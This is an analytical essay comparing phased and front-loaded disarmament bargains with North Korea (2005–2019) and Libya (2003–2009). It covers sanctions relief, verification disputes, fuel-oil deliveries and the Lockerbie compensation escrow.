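A more damaging dispute came from outside the talks. On 15 September 2005 the US Treasury designated Banco Delta Asia, a bank in Macau, as a money-laundering concern, and the bank froze about $25 million in North Korean accounts. The sum was small, but the Treasury's action scared banks elsewhere away from North Korean business. Sigal writes that some of the North Korean money that banks froze during this campaign came from crime, and much of it from ordinary trade. One senior American official described the strategy as "Squeeze them, but keep the negotiations going."

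Nothing in the joint statement prevented the Treasury from doing this. North Korea nevertheless held that "sanctions and dialogue cannot go together", and the talks were deadlocked for over 18 months, according to Insook Kim's *The Six-Party Talks and President Obama's North Korea Policy* (2009). In July 2006 North Korea fired seven missiles. On 9 October it tested its first nuclear device, and the Security Council imposed sanctions. Three weeks after the test, President Bush authorised Hill to offer a compromise on the frozen accounts, so whatever Washington intended, North Korea got a concession on the money only after it had exploded a bomb.

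Returning the money was harder than freezing it. To secure a deal in February 2007, American negotiators promised to resolve the matter within 30 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Talks Stalled by Banking Dispute*. They formally kept the promise in March, when the Treasury cleared the way for the release. *Statement by DAS Glaser on the Disposition of DPRK-Related Funds*, issued that month by Treasury official Daniel Glaser, announced an understanding with North Korea, which had proposed moving the money to an account at the Bank of China in Beijing. But the transfer stalled because banks were reluctant to handle money that the Treasury had linked to crime. North Korea's negotiator boycotted the talks and flew home, and the April deadline for shutting down Yongbyon passed with the reactor still running. Banco Delta Asia released the funds on 14 June. Inspectors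 confirmed the shutdown a month later, three months behind schedule.

Relief can therefore arrive long after a government decides to grant it, because the government can lift its own restriction but cannot easily make private companies act as if the restriction had never existed. A year later, Rice acknowledged that North Korea still had trouble using the international financial system.

*Banking Transfer Plays to North Korean Demands* (Klingner 2007) argued that the administration "needlessly undermined" its own diplomacy by linking a law-enforcement matter to the nuclear talks. But the administration had kept the two separate from September 2005 until after the nuclear test, and North Korea had stayed away from the talks. The more practical lesson is that, before the schedule starts, negotiators need to establish which of their colleagues' actions the other side will count as a breach.

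### Two plans in 2007

The February plan, reproduced in the Nautilus Institute's *Initial Actions for the Implementation of the Joint Statement* (2007), began with a 60-day phase. North Korea would shut and seal Yongbyon and readmit the IAEA, while the other governments began delivering 50,000 tons of heavy fuel oil. In a later phase without dates, North Korea would disable its facilities and declare all its nuclear programmes, and total aid would rise to the equivalent of one million tons of oil. The October plan, reproduced in the Nautilus Institute's *Second-Phase Actions for the Implementation of the September 2005 Joint Statement* (2007), filled in the details of that later phase.

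Washington's main concessions were political. It would stop applying the Trading with the Enemy Act, which restricts commerce with hostile states, to North Korea and would remove the country from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. Countries on the list face trade restrictions, and the US government must oppose loans to them from bodies such as the World Bank.

| Step | Who owed it | When it was due | What happened |
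|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown and sealing of Yongbyon | North Korea | April 2007 | July 2007 |
| First 50,000 tons of oil | The other parties | To begin by April 2007 | July 2007 |
| Disablement of three Yongbyon plants | North Korea | 31 December 2007 | 8 of 11 measures complete |
| "Complete and correct" declaration | North Korea | 31 December 2007 | June 2008, with disputed contents |
| Rest of the million tons of oil, or equivalent | The other parties | No date | About 745,000 tons in all by March 2009 |
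| End of Trading with the Enemy Act restrictions | United States | "In parallel" with North Korea's actions | June 2008 |
| Removal from the terrorism list | United States | "In parallel" with North Korea's actions | October 2008 |
| Dismantlement | North Korea | A third phase | Never negotiated |

The October 2007 plan set deadlines for both of North Korea's main obligations but none for the other governments' obligations. It also required a "complete and correct" declaration but provided no way to check it. The Agreed Framework had also postponed inspections, but it specified when they would be due, which the 2007 plan did not.

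### Oil against fuel rods

In November 2007 the parties agreed on 11 measures to disable the reactor, the reprocessing plant and the fuel fabrication plant. American officials said that if North Korea completed all of them, it would need at least a year to restart the plants. North Korea had completed eight by the end of 2007, according to Shin Yon Kim's *The Torturous Dilemma* (2010). The total was still eight in January 2009.

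The three unfinished measures all concerned the reactor and its fuel. Workers had to unload about 8,000 spent fuel rods before they could remove the machinery that moves the control rods. Peter Crail (2008) reported in *North Korea Moves to Restart Key Nuclear Plant* that the Americans also wanted to bend the fresh fuel rods so that they would not fit in the reactor, and that North Korea had still not agreed to this in September 2008.

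North Korea could speed up or slow down the unloading of the spent rods. At the end of 2007 it told the United States that it was cutting the number of shifts. In January 2008 it complained that only about 200,000 tons of oil had arrived, a fifth of the total. By July, the North Korean Foreign Ministry put disablement at more than 80 per cent complete and the economic payment at 40 per cent (Acronym Institute, *North Korea Foreign Ministry Statement on the disablement of Yonbyon*, 2008). That November North Korea halved the unloading rate from 30 rods a day to 15, again citing late aid. By mid-January 2009 it had removed about 6,000 rods.

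The other governments used the same rule. When North Korea missed the deadline for its declaration, a White House spokesman warned that it risked losing benefits, saying, "This is an action-for-action process". In September 2008, after North Korea had begun to undo some of the disablement, a Russian diplomat said Moscow would suspend part of its oil deliveries.

The six governments had not agreed on how much oil North Korea would receive for each disablement measure. By January 2008 it had completed 73 per cent of the measures and received a fifth of the oil. Those figures overstate how far ahead it was, because the remaining measures included the slowest work. By mid-August it had unloaded 4,740 fuel rods, or 59 per cent, and in July it had acknowledged receiving 40 per cent of the aid, so it was still ahead, but by much less. The governments did not set a common target until July 2008,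 when they agreed to finish both the disablement and the American and Russian oil deliveries by the end of October.

Manyin and Nikitin list what each donor had delivered by March 2009, counting steel and other equipment at its value in oil.

| Donor | Promised (tons) | Delivered (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Russia | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| China | 200,000 | 200,000 |
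| South Korea | 200,000 | 145,110 |
| Japan | 200,000 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 745,110 |

Japan was responsible for nearly four-fifths of the shortfall. It refused to contribute until North Korea accounted for the Japanese citizens its agents had abducted in the 1970s and 1980s. The February plan had set up a separate working group for each issue and provided that a delay in one should not, "in principle", affect the others. But Japan's refusal left a gap in the payments that North Korea could cite whenever it slowed down. The United States looked for substitute donors and got only conditional offers from Australia and New Zealand.

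Still, this part of the bargain worked roughly as Schelling's divided exchange should. When one side delayed, the other did too, and neither lost much. The United States spent $146 million on fuel oil, and the Yongbyon reactor made no new plutonium while the exchange continued.

### From the declaration to the breakdown

The declaration was much harder to divide. In November 2007 North Korea told American officials that it had about 30 kilograms of plutonium, but US estimates ranged from 40 to 50. It did not mention uranium enrichment or its suspected help with a reactor in Syria that Israel had bombed two months earlier. In December American technicians found traces of enriched uranium on aluminium tubes that North Korea had handed over. Washington later gave North Korea the benefit of the doubt, but both governments had seen how much a sample could reveal.

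Hill and his counterpart, Kim Kye Gwan, found a way round the problem in Singapore on 8 April 2008. North Korea would formally declare only its plutonium programme, and would "acknowledge" American concerns about uranium and Syria in a separate confidential document. In May it supplied more than 18,000 pages of operating records from Yongbyon.

On 26 June, almost six months late, North Korea handed its declaration to China. The declaration reportedly listed about 38 kilograms of plutonium, though some accounts say 37 or 31. President Bush lifted the Trading with the Enemy Act restrictions the same day and gave Congress the 45 days' notice the law requires before a delisting. On 27 June North Korea blew up the cooling tower at Yongbyon in front of foreign journalists, which the October plan had not required. The demolition resembled the opening gestures Osgood recommended, since it was public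 and North Korea gave up little. The tower had stood idle for a year, and North Korea billed the United States $2.5 million for the demolition.

The six governments met in Beijing from 10 to 12 July and agreed to set up a verification mechanism consisting of site visits, document reviews and interviews, but they left the details open. The United States then presented a draft protocol demanding "full access upon request to any site, facility or location", whether or not North Korea had declared it. China and Russia had strong reservations, and North Korea called the draft coercive.

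The 45 days ended on 11 August. The administration declined to delist North Korea without a verification protocol, and North Korea stopped disablement on 14 August. In September it had inspectors remove their seals and cameras from the reprocessing plant. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, estimated that the plant could run again about a month after workers put the equipment back. Workers had disabled it less than the other two facilities because much of it was highly radioactive.

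Hill went to Pyongyang in early October. On 11 October Rice took North Korea off the terrorism list, and North Korea resumed disablement within days. The U.S. State Department's *U.S.-North Korea Understandings on Verification* (2008) listed "sampling and forensic activities" among the agreed measures, but described the agreement itself as a joint document "and certain other understandings", some of them oral. Inspectors could enter undeclared sites only by "mutual consent", which gave North Korea a veto. At the State Department's *Briefing on North Korea* (2008) the same day, Paula DeSutter, the assistant secretary for verification, said North Korea had agreed to everything the United States wanted, though it "isn't tied up in a pretty bow".

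On 13 November North Korea denied that it had agreed to sampling. As Crail (2008) pointed out in *North Korea Hedges on Nuclear Sampling*, the statement dealt only with the written agreement, so it did not rule out an oral promise. Whether North Korea had promised sampling mattered because it could edit its records before handing them over, and samples of the reprocessing waste would provide an independent check. Hecker thought samples, together with access to the plants and their staff, would establish the amount of plutonium with "a high degree of confidence".

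When the six governments met again from 8 to 11 December, the United States, Japan and South Korea insisted on a written commitment to sampling. China offered vaguer wording, such as "scientific verification procedures", which according to Hill most delegations could accept. North Korea did not accept it, and the meeting failed.

Washington then announced that oil shipments would stop, but it had very little left to withhold. It finished delivering its own 200,000 tons that month and had already delisted North Korea. Russia's envoy said Moscow was "surprised" by the announcement and would complete its deliveries, and China also intended to continue, according to the Arms Control Association's *Six-Party Talks Stall Over Sampling*. The penalty was weaker than it looked because it depended on five donors acting together, and two of them disagreed about the offence.

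North Korea's expulsion of the inspectors followed the halt in aid less directly than Sigal suggests when he calls it retaliation. North Korea was still unloading rods in January 2009, while Chinese and Russian aid kept arriving. It left the talks only after the Security Council condemned its April launch of a long-range rocket, and it tested a second nuclear device in May.

### Who changed the terms

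North Korea argued that it had delivered its declaration but the United States had not yet delisted it. In a statement of 26 August, which the Acronym Institute published as *North Korea statement on suspending activities to disable nuclear facilities* (2008), the foreign ministry argued that no agreement made verification a condition for leaving the list. It maintained that verification belonged to the final phase and should happen together with checks that there were no American nuclear weapons in or around South Korea.

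American officials relied on the words "complete and correct". They could not tell whether a declaration was correct without a way to check it, and Hill called a declaration without a protocol "only half the obligation". Rice had also given some warning of the condition on 18 June, eight days before the declaration. She said in a speech that the United States would use the 45-day period to assess North Korea's cooperation on verification and would respond if it was insufficient.

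North Korea had the better argument about what the parties had agreed in October 2007. Rice had announced a new condition in her speech, but North Korea had not accepted it. Sigal quotes Rice as conceding that the administration had decided to "move up issues that were to be taken up in phase three". But North Korea also accused Washington of missing a "fixed date", although the October plan set none for delisting and the 45 days were a legal minimum. Its declaration was also incomplete by any ordinary standard, even if Hill had accepted the format.

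Joseph DeTrani, a former American envoy to the talks, gave a less sympathetic account. He wrote in The Washington Times (2015) that North Korea had refused to sign an agreement allowing monitors to visit any site at any time. His description fits the American draft of July better than the October package, in which Washington had already dropped its demand for such access.

Politics was part of the reason for the change. New hardline governments in Seoul and Tokyo demanded a written protocol, and Republican critics accused the administration of lowering its standards to keep the talks alive. But the United States also had a sound bargaining reason to raise verification early. Once it had made its second-phase concessions, it would have had nothing left to withhold from North Korea unless the two sides negotiated a third phase. By insisting on a protocol before delisting, it tried to use its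 last agreed concession to obtain a commitment the agreement had not required.

The US concessions were also worth less than North Korea may have hoped. Rice said in June that other laws would keep in place nearly every restriction that ending the Trading with the Enemy Act measures might have lifted. Delisting removed a stigma and one legal obstacle to international loans, but Crail (2008), in *Verification Dispute Stalls NK Nuclear Talks*, noted that Washington could still oppose them on other grounds. The administration used these limits to reassure critics at home, but they also meant that North Korea had less to lose if the deal failed.

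### Hanoi, February 2019

The order of steps was again at issue when President Donald Trump met the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un in Hanoi on 27 and 28 February 2019. By then North Korea had conducted six nuclear tests and had a uranium enrichment plant at Yongbyon as well as the old reactor. In 2018 Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, had called for a "Libya model" in which North Korea would give up its weapons first. North Korea still wanted to proceed in stages.

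The main dispute was over which sanctions the United States would lift in exchange for which parts of Yongbyon. Foreign Minister Ri Yong Ho said North Korea had offered to permanently dismantle all the plutonium and uranium production facilities there, with American experts present. In return, he said, it wanted relief from five of the 11 United Nations resolutions, specifically the parts that hurt its civilian economy. Trump told reporters that North Korea had wanted the sanctions lifted "in their entirety".

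These accounts differ less than they seem to, because the five resolutions supplied most of the economic pressure. Passed in 2016 and 2017, they included the bans on North Korean coal and textiles and the limits on its oil imports, while the older resolutions dealt mainly with weapons and luxury goods. American officials also complained that North Korea had not clearly defined what it meant by Yongbyon, a complex with hundreds of buildings. Trump said the United States knew of another enrichment site outside the complex.

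Both concessions would have been hard to reverse. North Korea would have needed years to rebuild the plants. The United States could not have restored the United Nations sanctions alone, because China or Russia could veto a new resolution. Choe Son Hui, North Korea's vice foreign minister, later said that Trump had been open to lifting sanctions with a clause that would reimpose them if nuclear work resumed. The two leaders left Hanoi without signing anything. Even the full exchange that Ri described would have left North Korea with its existing bombs and any enrichment plants outside Yongbyon.

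## Libya: weapons programmes removed within months, with relief close behind

Libya disarmed quickly, but the deal came slowly and grew out of a separate dispute over terrorism. On 21 December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over the Scottish town of Lockerbie, killing 270 people. Investigators named two Libyan officials as suspects, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions in 1992 and tightened them the next year. The United States already had its own sanctions, having listed Libya as a state sponsor of terrorism in 1979 and banned most trade in 1986.

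In April 1999 Libya handed over the suspects for trial, and the Council suspended its sanctions. A month later, in secret talks, Libyan officials offered to give up their chemical weapons. American officials insisted that Libya first settle with the victims' families and accept responsibility for the bombing, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Libya's Disarmament and Relations with the United States*. Serious talks about weapons did not begin for almost four years.

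Libya continued to pursue weapons in the meantime. In 2000 it ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges from the smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan. The CIA reported that after the UN suspension Libya also renewed its contacts with suppliers of chemical precursors, mainly in Western Europe. This is the closest the Libyan case comes to giving relief first, and it is a mild warning against doing so. The Council had eased its sanctions in return for two suspects, and Libya used its easier access to foreign suppliers to pursue weapons that the exchange did not cover. The suspension does not fully explain Libya's pursuit of weapons, however, because Libya had already revived its nuclear work in 1995 and bought its first centrifuges in 1997.

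In March 2003 Libyan intelligence officers approached their British counterparts about giving up the weapons programmes, and the Americans joined the talks. The British prime minister, Tony Blair, said Libya wanted to settle the matter as cooperatively as it had negotiated over Lockerbie. Libya said in a statement, reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Libya declares its intention to dismantle its Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003), that the Lockerbie agreement had convinced it that the two governments had no "secret agenda" against it. The earlier deal seems to have served as a test of good faith, much like the small opening step in Watson's model.

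On 4 October 2003 German and Italian authorities stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. American and British experts visited Libya that month and again in early December, and saw dozens of sites. DeSutter (2004), in *Testimony of Paula A. DeSutter*, told the Senate that Libya had shown them its enrichment centrifuges before it made any public pledge. American officials disagreed about how far the seizure influenced Libya. When Libya renounced its weapons on 19 December, the American and British governments already had a fair idea of what it owned. In the North Korean talks of 2007 and 2008, by contrast, the sequence broke down at the declaration.

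The rewards were much less clear. President Bush said only that Libya's "good faith will be returned", and a senior official denied that anyone had discussed lifting sanctions. A month later, Flynt Leverett, a former White House official, wrote that Washington had offered "an explicit quid pro quo" of sanctions relief for verified dismantlement, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lifts More Sanctions on Libya*. Libya's statement mentioned "great economic benefits" and a chance to obtain defensive weapons. The three governments published no schedule matching rewards to steps, so each could later remember the bargain differently.

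### What Libya had to give up

Libya had installed little of the enrichment equipment it acquired. The Congressional Research Service's *Disarming Libya* (2006) reports that in 1997 Libya acquired 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for another 200. By 2002 it had fully installed only one group of nine. It had received only two centrifuges of the advanced model. Khan had also supplied a bomb design, but Libyan officials told inspectors that they had nobody competent to judge it. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, visited in December 2003 and said that Libya was several years from a weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Vows to Dismantle WMD Program*. His agency had not known about the enrichment work.

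Libya's chemical weapons programme was further along. The country declared 24.7 tons of sulfur mustard, a blistering agent it had made between 1980 and 1990, along with 1,390 tons of precursor chemicals and 3,563 empty aerial bombs. It also had five North Korean Scud-C missiles with a range of up to 800 kilometres, and a larger stock of older, shorter-range Scud-Bs.

Libya therefore gave up less by disarming first than North Korea would have, since North Korea's plutonium programme was much more advanced. Libya's nuclear equipment was also easy to move, because much of it was loose components and documents.

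### Removal and relief by date

The United States granted nothing at first. *Disarming Libya* (Squassoni and Feickert, 2004) reports that on 5 January 2004 Bush renewed the national emergency on which many of the sanctions rested, saying that "verification of concrete steps" must follow Libya's declaration. Disarmament then went ahead in three phases. American and British teams removed the most dangerous items in the first phase and most of the equipment in the second. In the third, they interviewed Libyan scientists, collected documents and visited sites to check that nothing was missing.

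| Date | Removal and checking | Relief |
|---|---|---|
| January 2004 | Bomb designs and about 25 tons of nuclear and missile equipment and documents flown to the United States | None |
| 26 February 2004 | Second phase under way | End of the US travel ban; American companies free to negotiate a return to their old holdings |
| March 2004 | Over 3,300 empty chemical bombs destroyed; over 1,000 tons of equipment shipped out, including the Scud-Cs; at least 13 kilograms of unused highly enriched uranium flown to Russia | None |
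| 23 April 2004 | Most nuclear equipment gone | Most trade and investment permitted; end of US penalties on foreign investors in Libyan oil |
| 28 June 2004 | Checks continuing | US liaison office opened in Tripoli |
| 20 September 2004 | Last team of the third phase leaves | End of most remaining economic sanctions; about $1 billion in assets unfrozen; direct flights allowed |
| May and June 2006 | Chemical agents and spent reactor fuel still in Libya | Full diplomatic relations; removal from the terrorism list |
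| December 2009 | Last highly enriched uranium flown to Russia | |
| January 2014 | Last of the mustard destroyed | |
| January 2018 | Last precursor chemicals destroyed, in Germany | |

The first relief came ten weeks after the pledge. Spencer Abraham, the US energy secretary, estimated in March that the January airlift had carried only 5 per cent of what the United States would eventually recover. But that load included the items that would have been most useful to another buyer: the bomb designs, the advanced centrifuges and the uranium compound that centrifuges enrich.

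The relief came in instalments. At the hearing published as the House Committee on International Relations' *Disarmament of Libya's Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), DeSutter matched a set of American concessions to each completed phase. This still differed from action for action as the six parties practised it with North Korea, because Libya moved first every time and did not wait for the concessions for one phase before starting the next. The second phase began in mid-February, while the travel ban was still in force.

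It also helped that few governments had to act. Kerr noted in *U.S., UK Devising Plans for Libya Inspections* that no international body existed to verify the elimination of missiles or biological weapons. ElBaradei wanted the IAEA to handle the nuclear side alone, but the United States and Britain decided to remove the equipment themselves and let the agency verify the process. They did not need to collect money from 20 donors, whereas KEDO had done so to pay for its oil.

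Bush lifted most of the remaining economic sanctions on 20 September, the day the last team finished its fieldwork and left Tripoli. Two days later, DeSutter told Congress that verification was "essentially complete", but added that many of the documents had arrived only during the previous week and that officials were still reviewing thousands of pages.

By September 2004, each side had done most of what mattered to the other, but some steps remained. Libya still had its mustard agent, chemical weapons precursors and spent fuel from a research reactor, and it had five years to destroy its Scud-B missiles, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lifts Remaining Economic Sanctions Against Libya*. The United States still kept Libya on its terrorism list, so Libya could not buy American arms and faced controls on goods with military uses.

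The remaining chemical work went slowly. Libya was due to finish by April 2007, but it obtained extensions, and in June 2007 it cancelled a contract under which the United States was to help. It began destroying its mustard agent only in October 2010, and had destroyed 54 per cent of it when the machinery broke down in February 2011. The loss of pressure after 2004 may have contributed to the delay, but there were also practical reasons. The chemicals were in a remote part of the desert and needed a purpose-built plant, and an American official had put the cost at $100 million.

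A more serious failing emerged after Gaddafi's fall, when the new government reported in November 2011 two chemical stockpiles that his regime had never declared. The 2004 declaration listed only empty munitions, but the stock remaining in 2013 included 1.6 tons of mustard loaded into shells and bombs. DeSutter had testified in 2004 that Libya took the teams to every site they asked to see. But inspectors have to know which sites to ask for, so a cooperative government can still hide something from them.

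### The Lockerbie payments

Alongside the weapons deal, Libya negotiated a separate one on compensation for the Lockerbie bombing. In October 2002 it offered up to $10 million for each of the 270 deaths, according to the law firm Kreindler's *The Bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 Over Lockerbie*. It divided the offer into three payments, each due after a particular act of relief. Other governments therefore had to grant relief before Libya paid, whereas in the weapons deal Libya acted first.

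| Payment per victim | Condition | When the condition was met | Did Libya pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million | End of UN sanctions | 12 September 2003 | Yes |
| $4 million | End of specified US sanctions | 20 September 2004 | Yes |
| $2 million | Removal from the US terrorism list | End of June 2006 | Not until October 2008, under a new agreement |

A third party was to hold the money in escrow until the agreed conditions were met. This protected the families against the risk that Libya would get sanctions relief and then refuse to pay. It also gave them a financial interest in each lifting of sanctions, although they had no control over those decisions.

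Libya attached a deadline as well. Squassoni and Feickert write that if the US conditions were not met in time, each family would receive only $1 million more, instead of $6 million. Libya extended the deadline in April 2004 and again in July. A summary published by the U.S. Department of Justice gives the new deadline as 22 September, two days after Bush lifted the sanctions. If the deadline had passed first, the families would have stood to lose at least $3 million each, or about $800 million in all. The timing of Bush's decision fits the compensation deadline at least as well as it fits the progress of verification, though this may be a coincidence, since the last inspectors left on the same day and Libya had shown that it would grant extensions.

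The last payment depended on Libya's removal from the terrorism list, but Washington kept Libya on it, partly because of allegations that Libyans had plotted to assassinate Crown Prince Abdullah of Saudi Arabia. The escrow account expired, and Libya withdrew the money in February 2005, Good Morning America reported. When the United States took Libya off the list sixteen months later, the account was empty. The State Department urged Libya to extend the escrow arrangement and finish paying, but it also called compensation a matter between Libya and the families' lawyers, according to Voice of America. The Los Angeles Times' *Washington settles American suits against Libya* reported that in August 2008 Libya was still withholding the $2 million in a dispute over what the United States owed it in return.

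By then Libya had a new reason to settle. *Libya* (Blanchard, 2009) describes a law of January 2008 that made it easier for victims of terrorism to seize the assets of states that had sponsored it. The same month, an American judge ordered Libya and several of its officials to pay $6 billion over the bombing of a French airliner in 1989. American companies that did business with Libya now risked being drawn into the lawsuits. Members of Congress were also blocking money for a new embassy in Tripoli, and later the appointment of an ambassador.

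In August 2008 the two governments agreed on a fund for all such claims, with $1.5 billion for Americans and $300 million for Libyan victims of US air strikes in 1986. The American share included $536 million for the last Lockerbie payment, or $2 million for each of 268 families. Libya finished paying the $1.5 billion on 31 October, and Bush restored its immunity from terrorism lawsuits the same day, according to CBS News' *Libya Finishes Paying U.S. Terror Victims*.

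The families' money therefore came 28 months after the United States had met the original condition, and Libya received an extra reward for paying it. The first two instalments worked because relief came while the money was still in escrow and Libya still wanted something more. Once Libya was off the terrorism list, it had little to gain by paying until Congress and the courts made refusal expensive. A longer-lasting escrow account would probably have prevented the problem.

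### Complaints, and seven casks of uranium

Libya was dissatisfied almost from the start. Ludovica Castelli, writing for the Stimson Center, dates the frustration to late 2004, when the security assurances and weapons Libya expected had not arrived. Libya also thought the sanctions were ending too slowly. This complaint is weak on trade, because the United States had removed most of its economic restrictions within nine months of the pledge.

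The military complaint was better founded. Libya's statement of December 2003 had mentioned defensive weapons, and Libya's place on the American terrorism list blocked most American arms sales until mid-2006. Eight C-130 transport planes that Libya had bought in the 1970s were still in storage in the American state of Georgia in 2009. Libya had also hoped to sell its old missiles. According to one account, it asked the United States in February 2005 to buy 417 Scuds at $2 million each, and Washington bought ten for testing.

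In November 2009 Libya showed its dissatisfaction by halting the removal of the last of its highly enriched uranium, 5.2 kilograms in spent reactor fuel. A Russian plane was due to collect it under agreements with Washington and Moscow. Libya stopped the preparations on 20 November without explanation, and the plane left empty five days later. The U.S. Embassy Tripoli's *Libya Halts Highly Enriched Uranium Fuel Transfer* (2009), a secret cable that later leaked, describes seven five-ton casks at a site where visiting experts had seen one armed guard. The experts warned that within three months the fuel could become hot enough to crack the casks and release radioactive material.

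On 27 November Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam told the American ambassador that Libya was "fed up". The U.S. Embassy Tripoli's *Libyans Seek Renewed Commitment From U.S. In Return For* (2009) records his complaint that Libya had disarmed in return for "compensation" it never received. His list included conventional weapons, military cooperation, a nuclear medicine centre and a trade agreement. He also wanted help with the cost of destroying the chemical weapons, and called it an insult to his father that Libya's centrifuges were in the United States. The ambassador replied that Libya had caused many of the delays itself, for example by leaving a military sales agreement unsigned for months and holding up visas for American officials. He also brought up the hero's welcome that Saif had given the convicted Lockerbie bomber, Abdel Basset al-Megrahi, that August.

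Both men had a point, and the vague terms of 2003 made the argument hard to settle. For the moment, though, Saif asked only for a message to his father reaffirming the American commitment to the relationship, and promised to release the shipment once the message arrived. Libya told Russia on 15 December that the transfer could proceed, and the casks left on the 21st. The U.S. Embassy Tripoli's *Final HEU Shipment Departs Libya* (2009) treats that flight as completing Libya's nuclear commitments, six years after the pledge.

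Libya had little left to bargain with. It could no longer threaten to resume enrichment, because the United States had destroyed the centrifuges it had taken away. The casks held too little fuel for an ordinary uranium bomb, and the Americans were worried about a leak or a theft, which would have hurt Libya as well. Libya held back the fuel, its last leverage, for a month, then gave it up without receiving most of what Saif had listed.

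### The war of 2011 and the "Libya model"

In February 2011, protests against Gaddafi grew into a civil war. The Security Council imposed new sanctions on his regime that month, and in March it authorised a no-fly zone, which NATO enforced. Rebels captured and killed Gaddafi on 20 October.

Gaddafi's death has led many people to conclude that the West broke the bargain of 2003. That judgement rests on two claims, and the evidence for them differs. The first, that Libya never received its relief, is mostly false. Libya regained its trade, frozen money, diplomatic relations and legal immunity, though some of these took longer than it had expected and it never got the military cooperation it wanted. New sanctions in 2011 took back part of the relief, but the UN Security Council imposed them because Gaddafi's forces were attacking civilians. Libya's undeclared chemical weapons were still unknown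 then, so they could not have been the reason.

The second claim, that disarmament failed to keep the regime safe, is true, but the United States had not promised safety. DeSutter told Congress in 2004, "We have not made promises, we have not made security assurances", though she added that Washington wanted Libya to believe its security had not suffered. Britain went a little further in June 2006, when it pledged to seek Security Council action if another state attacked Libya with chemical or biological weapons, and to help strengthen Libya's defences. That pledge did not cover a rebellion or an attack with conventional weapons.

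It is harder to say whether Gaddafi would have survived if he had kept his programmes. A finished nuclear weapon would probably have made NATO more cautious, but in 2003 Libya was years from having one, and the seizure of the centrifuge shipment had exposed part of its supply line. In 2011 Gaddafi still had about 11 tons of declared mustard agent, which did not deter the intervention. By disarming, he gave up only the possibility of a future deterrent.

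Other governments drew their own lesson without needing to resolve that question. North Korea described Libya's disarmament as "an invasion tactic to disarm the country". In 2016 its state news agency said that the regimes of Saddam Hussein and Gaddafi "could not escape the fate of destruction" after giving up their nuclear programmes. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Gaddafi for shipping his equipment to the West in return for incentives, which Khamenei compared to a child's sweets. Both governments could use the story to justify programmes they already wanted. Even so, a state that fears an attack has good reason to notice that eight years of improving relations did not protect Gaddafi.

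In 2004 John Bolton led the American side of the committee that supervised the rest of Libya's disarmament. In television interviews in April 2018, he urged a "Libya model" for North Korea, with disarmament complete before the rewards. That was stricter than what happened in Libya, where relief began while much of the work was still to be done.

North Korea responded to what later happened to Libya. In May Kim Kye Gwan, who had negotiated with Hill ten years earlier, rejected the comparison with Libya and threatened to reconsider the planned summit with Trump. Trump then said he was not pursuing the Libya model, which he took to mean Gaddafi's military defeat. He added that something similar would most likely happen if Kim Jong Un refused a deal.

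## How much of each outcome the order explains

North Korea now has nuclear weapons, after two phased deals with it broke down. Libya, which handed over its nuclear equipment before most of its relief arrived, has none. These outcomes might suggest that phased exchange fails and front-loaded disarmament works. American officials drew a version of this conclusion in the 2000s. According to Democracy Journal's *Strategic Mistake*, they wanted North Korea and Iran to begin with a "strategic decision" to eliminate their programmes, as Libya had done.

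But the countries differed in much more than the order of steps.

| | North Korea, 1994–2002 | North Korea, 2005–09 | Libya, 2003–04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme | Working reactor; perhaps enough plutonium for one or two bombs | Same reactor; first bomb test in 2006 | Nine installed centrifuges; years from a bomb |
| What the leader wanted | Better relations with Washington and electricity, with a weapons option in reserve | The same, plus an end to financial pressure | An end to US sanctions; investment in oil |
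| Outside protector | China, though North Korea felt abandoned by it | China and Russia, both in the talks | None |
| Military threat | Serious in 1994, but war would have endangered Seoul | Lower, with US forces busy in Iraq | US air strikes in 1986; invasion of Iraq in 2003 |
| Inspection | Constant at five sites, weak elsewhere | Good at Yongbyon; no agreed check on the declaration | Wide access, though teams missed some chemical weapons |
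| Time to undo restraint | Months | Months to a year | Years, for nuclear work |
| How easily relief could stop | Oil at once | Oil at once; the terrorism listing more slowly | By presidential order, at a cost to US companies |
| Cost of relief to those granting it | High: yearly oil and a $4.6 billion reactor project | Moderate: a million tons of oil or its equivalent | Low or negative |

Almost every difference in the table made a quick deal easier with Libya. US oil companies also stood to profit from sanctions relief. *Who “Won” Libya?* (Jentleson and Whytock, 2006) notes that four of them had left behind assets worth $2 billion, and that major oil companies were pressing Washington to ease the sanctions. Nobody lobbied Washington to pay for North Korea's fuel oil. With this many differences and only two countries, comparing outcomes cannot isolate the effect of the order.

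Comparing different orders within one country is more informative. In 2003 the Bush administration asked North Korea to disarm first, and got no deal. Hecker and Serbin (2021) report in *North Korea Hinge Points* that when Hecker visited Yongbyon in January 2004, the reactor was running and workers had reprocessed all 8,000 stored fuel rods. The Trump administration made the same demand at Hanoi in 2019, and again there was no deal. According to Sigal and von Hippel (2023), in a review of Hecker's book *Hinge Points*, it wanted North Korea to eliminate all its nuclear activities and long-range missiles before the United States eased sanctions significantly. By contrast, the Yongbyon reactor made no plutonium while either phased exchange was working. The periods are not closely comparable, since North Korea had dozens of bombs' worth of material by 2019, but they suggest that phased exchanges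 worked better with North Korea than demands to disarm first.

### Why Libya agreed

Libya's own history also mixes the two orders. Jentleson and Whytock divide American policy into three phases: sanctions and air strikes under President Reagan, which failed; wider sanctions from 1989 to 1998, which had mixed results; and direct talks from 1999, which succeeded. They credit the success to a strategy that combined credible pressure with matched concessions and sought to change Libya's policies, not its regime. The Lockerbie handover was one such exchange. Britain restored diplomatic relations only after a settlement over Yvonne Fletcher, a police officer shot dead from inside the Libyan mission in London in 1984. The European Union lifted its diplomatic sanctions and some economic ones after Libya renounced terrorism. On this account, the disarmament of 2004 was the last and largest step in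 an exchange that had begun five years earlier.

According to *They Will Laugh at Us*, a book chapter on Libya's decision, from 1998 relief from UN sanctions depended on Lockerbie and relief from American sanctions depended on weapons. This helped make those steps possible, because Libya could concede one issue at a time and get sanctions relief for each.

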